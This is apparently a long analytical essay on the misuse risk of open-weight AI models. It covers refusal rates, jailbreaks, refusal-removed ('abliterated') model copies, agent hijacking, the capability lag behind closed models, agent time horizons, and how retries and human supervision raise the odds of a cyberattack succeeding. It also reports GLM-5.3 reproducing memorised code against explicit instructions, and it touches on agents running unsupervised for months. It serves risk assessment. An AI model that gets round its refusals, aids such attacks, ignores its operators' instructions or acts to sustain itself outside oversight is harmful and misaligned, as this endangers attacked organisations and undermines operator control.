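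Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. Someone searching published code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention. The study therefore supports the view that capability was the limit on hacking in August 2025, because gpt-oss would already attempt the tasks and even OpenAI's further training couldn't make it much better at them.

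Some features of the method exaggerate how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. The team retrained only gpt-oss, and the models it was compared with might have scored higher after the same retraining. Other features make gpt-oss look safer than it was. The harnesses were simple and the hacking examples included no previously unknown flaws in real software, so a group with better harnesses or data might have got more out of the same weights.

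### What METR could and couldn't check

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside reviewers to look for weaknesses in the experiments. One of them was METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI restricted the review to changes it could make within 14 working days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR counted eight, including five of the urgent ones. Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which the older model o3 had not already beaten human experts. A model's ProtocolQA score could therefore decide whether OpenAI classed the model as "High" risk. The early version of the test overestimated what models could do, and OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.

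The sixth urgent recommendation was that OpenAI explain what score would make a model "High" risk. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or its reasoning. Readers can therefore compare gpt-oss with o3, but can't check how far either model was from those thresholds.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its statement before publication. METR's discussion of the missing thresholds originally referred to differences between the draft and the published paper, but METR deleted that reference at OpenAI's request. METR says its conclusions did not change, but an outside review is less reassuring when the company under review can keep the relevant evidence confidential.

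OpenAI's study also assumed that the attacker does all the extra training. METR points out that a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for ordinary research and then publish the new weights. An attacker could start from that model without paying for the training.

### Models that hardly refuse

Some open-weight models released in 2026 refuse so few harmful requests that an attacker may not need to remove their safety training. The non-profit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on offensive hacking and on dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

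The UK AI Security Institute similarly reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, mostly when a task involved reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates without its source code), and the testers tried again a few times.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was less critical. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls the model's performance on safeguards and security mixed. The model refused most of the 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts intended to get around refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

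CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks as an agent. Each required it to build a program that exploited a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. On sensitive biology questions, it complied more often and gave more detail than the American models, but complied less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

The testers' results are compatible if GLM-5.2 responds mainly to the stated purpose of a request. A request that names no victim and asks for an exploit for a known browser flaw looks like routine work at a security company. The tasks used by SaferAI and the British institute were probably closer to that than to CAISI's openly malicious requests.

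The word "mixed" also covers a separate problem called agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document to make another person's agent misbehave. GLM-5.2 resisted all the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried. This resistance protects an honest user from outsiders but does not stop a hostile user.

CAISI tested the American models with their developers' external filters on and ran GLM-5.2 from its weights alone. These are the conditions a misuser would face, though they may make the comparison look unfair. CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

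For GLM-5.2, w is therefore close to 1 when a hacking task comes with no stated purpose, and much lower when the request is openly criminal. Removing refusals adds very little for an operator who leaves the purpose out, because the released model already does the work. The safeguards on its successor, GLM-5.3, are no great obstacle either. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of their tests at Anthropic.

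Refusals can prevent more misuse in biology than in hacking, because a question about making a pathogen easier to spread reveals a dangerous purpose even if the person asking doesn't state one. Gpt-oss never refused a hacking test but refused every Gryphon question, and removing its refusals improved its biology scores but not its hacking. Removing refusals therefore probably matters more for biological misuse than for cyberattacks, even though public discussion of refusal-free models is mostly about hacking.

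### Who still has to remove anything

An attacker who runs into refusals can usually download a copy of the model without them. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (the name of a removal tool), according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Two months earlier, WYSU had reported over 6,000 abliterated models alone, up from about 600 in 2024.

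These counts are a poor measure of how many dangerous models exist. Toh and Jain note that many of the models on such sites are variants of a few original releases. A tag also does not prove that a model will answer every request. But the listings do include versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are among the best open-weight models available.

Hugging Face bans models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or write malicious code. It is unclear whether the ban covers a model that has only been changed to stop refusing requests. In early October the site took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking, but Stokel-Walker found other versions still available in November. The banned version had appeared on the site within about six weeks of GLM-5.3's original release.

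Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing safety training only "turns a model into an answering machine". Weidmann is right that wanting such a model doesn't prove bad intent. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes that from offering everyone a model with them already removed.

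Only one person has to pay to remove a model's safety training, because others can download the result. If removal costs $8,000 and a thousand people download the modified model, that is $8 per person, and the person who did the work has usually paid all of it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) cites earlier research showing that cybercriminals increasingly build malicious services on uncensored models, so a customer of such a service can get compliant answers without choosing a model or handling its weights.

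Closed models are harder to misuse, though their refusals also fail. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request. xAI and Google can at least block a jailbreak once they learn of it.

The refusals in an open-weight model probably still stop some people, such as someone who makes an openly criminal request on impulse and gives up when the model refuses. Refusals may also delay attackers for a few weeks after a release, until somebody posts a copy with the refusals removed. But anyone who plans to run a destructive agent on a leading open-weight model also needs hardware and a harness, and choosing such a copy is much easier than getting those. For people who can run such an agent, w is already close to 1, and the damage they can do depends on how capable the model is.

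## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight models reach each level of capability later than closed ones. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level and an open-weight model first reaching it. The score gap, a separate measure, is the difference between the scores of the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a single date.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares the best closed and open-weight models on 3 December 2026 by score and by time, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which was 31 points lower. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 on 1 September, so the open-weight model was 93 days behind.

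How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the date of measurement. Raschka puts the lag at 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka's release-day figures for other models are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Because the lag is shortest on release day, an average over several months is a better guide.

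### How Epoch combines benchmarks

Most of the widely quoted averages come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Capabilities Index draws on nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. One benchmark would not be enough, because early models score close to zero on a hard test and later ones close to full marks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure all past models with one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

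Epoch gets around this with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. In its usual form, the method predicts a model's score on a benchmark like this:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the recorded scores.

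Suppose one model took an easy test and a medium one, while a newer model took the medium test and a hard one. Their results on the medium test show how far apart the models are, which makes it possible to work out how much harder the hard test is than the easy one. Models therefore don't all have to take every benchmark, which *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists as one of the method's advantages. However, the margin of error is wide for models with few results.

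The scale also shifts a little when Epoch adds results. In October 2025, its data put OpenAI's o3 at about 144 and GPT-5 at 150. By May 2026, o3's score had risen to about 147, while GPT-5's was still 150. A seven-point gap in one edition is therefore not quite the same as a seven-point gap in another.

### From a year to four months

The often repeated estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by "about a year" goes back to Epoch AI's work in 2024. Some models took about that long to catch up. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 had been out for about 14 months when DeepSeek-V2 matched it.

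In October 2025 Epoch AI reported an average lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and an average score gap of seven points. Part of the drop from the older figure must come from the change of method, because the October average covers everything since January 2023, including the period that the older figure described. The drop therefore doesn't show that open-weight developers closed three quarters of the distance in a year. The lag also varied widely around the average. Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for a few weeks in 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

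In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since the start of the year, with a score gap of eight points (interval 7 to 11). Epoch describes the lag as slightly larger than the October figure, but the half-month difference is well inside October's margin of error, so it is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind.

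Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, yet the lag is only four months. This is partly because closed models improve in jumps. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, just above GPT-5's 150 from the previous August. Its lag is measured from when a closed model first passed 151.6, which Gemini 3 Pro did in November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind at release, although GPT-5, with nearly the same score, was already eight months old.

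Epoch also has a rule for ties that favors open-weight models. Because every score is an estimate, Epoch recalculates the whole index many times from random samples of the results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

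CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also estimated the gap at about six months, using its own benchmarks and a similar statistical method. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

A forum analysis from 2026 gives longer lags. For 17 benchmarks, it measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model passing the same score, usually at steps of five percentage points. The lag was about four to six months on the nine benchmarks whose questions are public, and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Both lags had grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out.

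Private tests are harder to train for, so the longer figure deserves some weight, but it may be too long. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes work slightly worse than the originals. Some of the "private" benchmarks had also partly leaked to closed developers, which would make closed models reach each score sooner. Four months is the best single figure for general ability on standard tests, but the lag on unfamiliar work is probably longer.

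### The lag in hacking

There are several independent measurements of cyber skills, and they agree fairly well. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, gave models 70 short tasks that each test one skill, such as reverse engineering or finding flaws in websites, and also tested them in simulated company networks. CAISI combined several hacking benchmarks. Epoch built a cyber version of its index from about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model constructs exploits, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the resulting scores in *The Epoch Brief*.

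| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined benchmarks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
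| Mantell and Stewart, Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6–7 months, as of October |

The lag in hacking has shortened by AISI's tests, which had earlier found lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's results also fit a shorter lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* counts to October, but Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, and counting to that day gives a lag of between four and six months. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which compares models by how long their hacking tasks would take a human expert, estimates that the earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

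The lag also varies within AISI's own results. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven in the simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. In the main network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not at the frontier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of what they were doing. Still, the longer lag may matter more to someone who wants an agent to work unsupervised.

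### Reasons to distrust the figures

A developer can raise a model's scores on public benchmarks without making it equally better at other tasks. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, while GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On an unpublished CAISI test in which a model has to rewrite software tools in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

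Tuning may not explain all of that difference, because strong models score close together near the top of an easier test. On the mathematics benchmarks in the same report, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99%, nearly the same as the closed models. But Epoch saw a similar pattern when it gave models tasks from its own office. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best closed models did well on defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

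An attacker's target is unfamiliar in the same way, which suggests that the public figures somewhat overstate how useful open-weight models are to attackers. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker who has the weights can spend months improving the harness or training the model for one kind of job.

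Epoch can only rate models that have enough public results, and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best ones. When they do, open-weight models trail the best existing model by longer than they trail the best one on sale. This extra lag supports the capability argument less than it seems to, because a hospital or software company can't prepare using a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use. Defenders can start preparing only when the laboratory gives them access or at least a warning.

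Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. If open-weight developers depend on it, they can follow closed models but not easily overtake them, and the companies that make closed models could lengthen the lag by making their outputs harder to collect.

It is hard to say how much of the pace is due to distillation. Cornelißen quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 less than two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Outputs from a stronger model would be most useful in post-training, but a company can also generate its own examples.

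Claude Mythos Preview is a partial test of whether restricting access to a model lengthens the lag. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, which should have made its outputs hard to collect. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic still judged that GLM-5.3 had made similar hacking skills openly available within five months. But GPT-5.5, which is nearly as strong by Epoch's measure, was available to paying customers from April, so the lag might have been longer if every company had restricted its best model.

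Few people own the Nvidia data-centre processors that CAISI needed to run GLM-5.2, but open-weight models are cheap to use through a hosting service. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens in one of its simulated networks costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

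An attacker who rents whole machines to avoid a hosting service's monitoring would pay more, since the machines cost money even when idle. The extra cost would not stop a criminal group that expects to steal far more than it spends.

Even this obstacle shrinks with time. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Somala and Emberson found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best AI performance within a year. If that held for hacking, an ability that first appeared in April 2026 would be available on a gaming computer by April 2027. But the finding is about general performance and predates the very large models of 2026, so hacking ability may take longer to reach home computers.

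### A delay is not a ceiling

The lag only delays what open-weight models can do, though people who find it reassuring often talk as if it were a limit on capability. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Open-weight models would reach that level in August if the lag is four months, or in November if it is seven.

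In July AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and at first made it available only to selected security partners. It released the weights two weeks later. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, slightly below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), though some of these scores come from only a few tests. Anthropic, which has an interest because it sells closed models, was less cautious and wrote in September that similarly capable models had arrived. Whether GLM-5.3 matched the closed models or fell slightly short, the prediction from the lag was roughly right.

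Closed models had improved further by then. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on the same index in October. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, without their cyber safeguards, broke into a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will reach the October level between February and May 2027.

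That forecast could be wrong if a new technique stays secret for longer, open-weight developers run short of computing power, or they decide to stop publishing their strongest models. The last of these might largely cap what open-weight models can do, rather than just delay their progress. However, Z.ai released its model's weights after a two-week pause over the model's hacking ability, so a developer's hesitation doesn't always prevent a release.

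What an attacker can do with an open-weight model depends on the model's absolute ability, regardless of how far it trails the best closed model. DeepSeek-V2 arrived 14 months after GPT-4, but it would have been fairly harmless even without that delay, because GPT-4 could not do much damage either.

The lag gives defenders time to prepare, which lowers s, the chance that a complying agent makes the difference. Anthropic used the restricted release of Mythos Preview in this way, through Project Glasswing. Participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Once a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix and every user has to install it. Four months is plenty for a web browser that updates itself, but very little for a factory controller or a hospital scanner that its owner has not updated in years.

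## Whether agents can carry long tasks through

The case for staying calm about open-weight agents depends heavily on the length of the task. Causing a catastrophe takes many steps, agents make mistakes, and one bad mistake can end a project.

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task. The agent's chance of finishing is then p^n. Over 32 steps, an agent that gets 98% of its steps right finishes about 52% of its attempts, and one that gets 90% right finishes about 3%. Finishing 90% of attempts would require getting 99.7% of steps right. An agent can therefore look competent in a short demonstration and still rarely finish a long project. But a modest gain in reliability, from 90% to 98% per step, makes the agent about 15 times as likely to finish.

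The formula assumes that the agent can never undo a mistake. In practice, an agent that runs a faulty command usually gets an error message and can try something else. If it gets 90% of its steps right on the first try and then repairs four fifths of its errors, it effectively succeeds at 98% of steps, and its chance of finishing rises from 3% to 52%.

Steps also differ in difficulty. If an agent can easily do 31 of a task's 32 steps (97%) but can't do the other one, it never finishes. Steps affect one another too. A wrong guess early on can spoil everything that follows, while finding an administrator's password may make the next ten steps easy.

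### Tasks measured in human hours

METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, because steps are awkward to count. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to how long the tasks take people, and finds where the curve crosses 50%, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

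A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent can work. Agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. The human times come mostly from contractors who had never seen the project before, so an employee who knew it well would often need less time.

| Closed model | When METR reported its horizon | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
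| o3 | April 2025 | About 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

The later time-horizon estimates are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because METR's test suite had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of them. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. METR later warned that its suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

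The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks. The work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from The Information's account of that update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays that account, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

There is less data on open-weight models. As of May 2026, the newest one on METR's list was Kimi K2 Thinking, which METR added in November 2025. The lag still allows a rough guess at their horizons. If horizons double every 3.6 months and GPT-6 Astra's is 40 hours, a model four months behind would have a horizon of about 19 hours, and one seven months behind about 10. The true figures may be lower, because open-weight models seem to lag further behind on unfamiliar work.

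*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time of METR's time horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings of human workers were systematically too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

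*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth in time horizons less impressive than it looked, but not the growth since 2025, which has all been on longer tasks.

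### How quickly success falls with length

An agent's horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, but someone planning a catastrophe would want to know the odds on a task ten times as long. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then complete 25% of two-hour tasks, 6% of four-hour tasks, and about one in a trillion 40-hour tasks.

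If that were right, long projects would be out of reach until horizons became nearly as long as the projects. But Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that for every model tested, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task continues. Hamilton's model is equivalent to this formula:

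Chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k describes how the failure rate changes over time. The rate is constant when k is 1, as Ord first assumed, and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and the estimate for people is about 0.37.

| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
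|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents do worse on short tasks than Ord first thought, and much better on long ones. On a task ten times as long as those it completes half the time, an agent succeeds about once in 16 attempts, rather than the once in a thousand he first estimated. Both rates are too low to be useful to a business, but the difference matters a great deal to an attacker who needs only one success.

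This table's estimates for the longest tasks are uncertain. METR's own curve has a different shape and fits the data slightly better, and the two curves give very different odds of success for tasks far from the horizon. The failure rate could also fall during a task without agents becoming more reliable as they work. If an agent can do some tasks and not others, most of its failures will come early, on the tasks it cannot do, and the attempts still running will mostly be on tasks it can do. In that case, the 6% may be an average of a few long tasks that the agent does easily and many that it can never do.

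### Benchmarks and ordinary work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the results. Real work is often harder to judge, and agents do worse at it. METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

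Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models real tasks from its own office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its Capabilities Index. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts, a serious weakness on a long project because early errors go uncorrected.

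*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often agents finish the jobs that OpenAI's own researchers give them. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents handled 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such data discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam estimates that METR's method would have given September's best model an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times the figure Naam derives from OpenAI's internal data, so the derived figure must be about 12 minutes. Agents with this 12-minute horizon at 80% reliability also finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. This is roughly the pattern in Hamilton's model, where agents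 fail many short tasks and still complete some long ones.

Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since researchers may give agents tasks that nobody could do, whereas METR chooses tasks with a clear solution. Still, three organisations have now found that agents do worse on the organisations' own work than on clean tests.

Hacking lies somewhere in between. An agent trying to get into a computer learns at once whether a password works or a program crashes, so it can correct itself without much judgment. But it doesn't know the network in advance, and someone may be trying to stop it.

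### The Last Ones

The main simulated network in AISI's tests is called The Last Ones. The attack on it has 32 steps and spans about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The agent starts with access to one part of the network and has to work through the rest. AISI gave each model ten runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

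GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11. It then stalled, and in the end got about as far as Opus 4.5.

If GLM-5.2 had the same small chance of failing at every step, its progress should have tailed off gradually. A stall after 11 successful steps seems more likely to come from a particular obstacle, though that figure is an average over ten runs, which may have varied a lot. AISI acknowledges that the model could have stalled because it lacked either hacking skill or persistence.

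An attacker might be able to fix a model's lack of persistence with a better harness, for example one that keeps clearer notes of what the agent has tried. To make up for a lack of skill, the attacker needs a better model, further training or an expert.

The Last Ones is also easier to attack than a well-defended company. It has no security staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the agent is not penalised for setting off alarms. A model that finished all 32 steps might still fail against a competent defender, though many real organisations are not well defended.

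### GLM-5.3 in multistage attacks

GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, got further, though in a different set of tests. The company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. In these, a model has to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover when an approach fails. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks and completed three at least once. Irregular called this its strongest result for an open-weight model.

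In those three attacks, the agent used its access to one application to reach internal services, and it coordinated work across several machines. It also wrote its own scripts and repaired them when they broke. The p^n formula leaves out this ability to repair, which suggests that accumulating errors alone don't explain the model's limits on long tasks. Irregular had seen the first signs of the same progression in closed models with GPT-5.2, released about eight months before GLM-5.3.

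The model still failed ten of the 13 scenarios every time. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the code from memory, which gave it a clue or helped confirm what it had found. Its score therefore overstates how well it would find flaws in code it had never seen.

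GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code after Irregular explicitly told it not to. Irregular meant this as a warning to companies that deploy the model, but it applies to criminals too. An attacker who tells an agent to avoid detection, or to leave a certain machine alone, can't be sure it will obey.

### What cheap retries change

An attacker can often tolerate failed attempts, whereas a company that wants an agent to do its accounts needs the agent to be right nearly every time. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each of 32 steps right has a 3.4% chance of completing them all, but an 82% chance of doing so at least once in 50 independent attempts. AISI estimates that a run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so 50 attempts would cost about $2,300.

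The 3.4% success rate for GLM-5.2 is calculated from the formula, not measured, and the model's real chance of finishing The Last Ones may be zero. Ten runs are too few to tell the difference, because an agent with a 3.4% chance would fail all ten about 71% of the time. A small test can therefore miss rare successes, which matter to an attacker who has money to spend and cares about the best the agent can do.

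Retries help less when the attempts fail for the same reason. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks close to its time horizon, which take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so unlimited retries would raise its success rate only from about a half to about two thirds.

The same could be true of the 3.4%. Suppose the agent can never get into nine tenths of company networks and has a 34% chance with each attempt on the others. Its average success rate is still 3.4%, but 50 attempts on one randomly chosen company would produce at least one success only about 10% of the time. Trying 50 different companies once each would bring that chance back to about 82%. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker who will accept any victim more than one who needs a particular target,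 such as one city's power grid.

Real attempts can also alert the defenders. If each failed attempt had a one-in-ten chance of doing so and ending the campaign, the chance of success within 50 attempts would drop from 82% to 26%. With a one-in-two chance, it would drop to about 7%. Attackers can avoid some of this risk by moving on to other victims, but security companies share information about attacks, so the fiftieth victim may be better prepared than the first.

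When an agent works on the attacker's own machines, for example to test malicious software on a copy of the target's system, its mistakes don't set off the target's alarms. Its unreliability therefore does little to protect the target at that stage.

### A person who helps the agent

Most attackers would supervise the agent. Suppose a person saves the agent's progress after every eight steps and repeats only the part that failed. An agent that gets 90% of its steps right completes eight in a row 43% of the time, so it would need about nine eight-step runs on average to complete all 32 steps. Without saved progress, it would need about 29 attempts at the full task.

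This works only if the task can be divided. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems are unrelated. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. An attack on a network can be only partly divided. Once the agent has a working password, it can usually start again from there, but it also needs to remember which machines it has tried and what it found on them.

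A person can also supply judgment that agents lack, by picking a promising target, noticing when the agent is repeating steps without making progress, or checking whether supposedly stolen data is real. This takes the person little time but helps where agents are weakest. A 50% horizon of 10 or 20 hours therefore understates what a person and an agent can do together.

How much the person can contribute depends on why the agent stalls. If GLM-5.2 stopped after step 11 because it lost track of its plan, a novice could restart it with a summary of its progress. If it stopped because it lacked the technique needed for step 12, only someone with better hacking skills could help, and that person might have managed without the agent. A refusal-free model would let people carry out a 20-hour attack they could never do themselves in the first case, but would mostly save experts some time in the second.

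Supervision limits the scale of an operation, because an attacker who has to check each agent every hour can't run a thousand of them. But one person with a few agents can carry out a serious break-in, so agents' failure at long tasks is weaker evidence of safety when the attacker is willing to supervise the agents.

### Agents left to themselves

The claim that capability limits these agents is much stronger for an agent that has to survive and act alone for months. Nobody will restart it after a crash or find it another server if the hosting company closes its account. Many of its tasks are short, such as paying bills and moving files, but it has to keep getting them right. An agent with a 99% chance of surviving each day has about a 16% chance of lasting six months.

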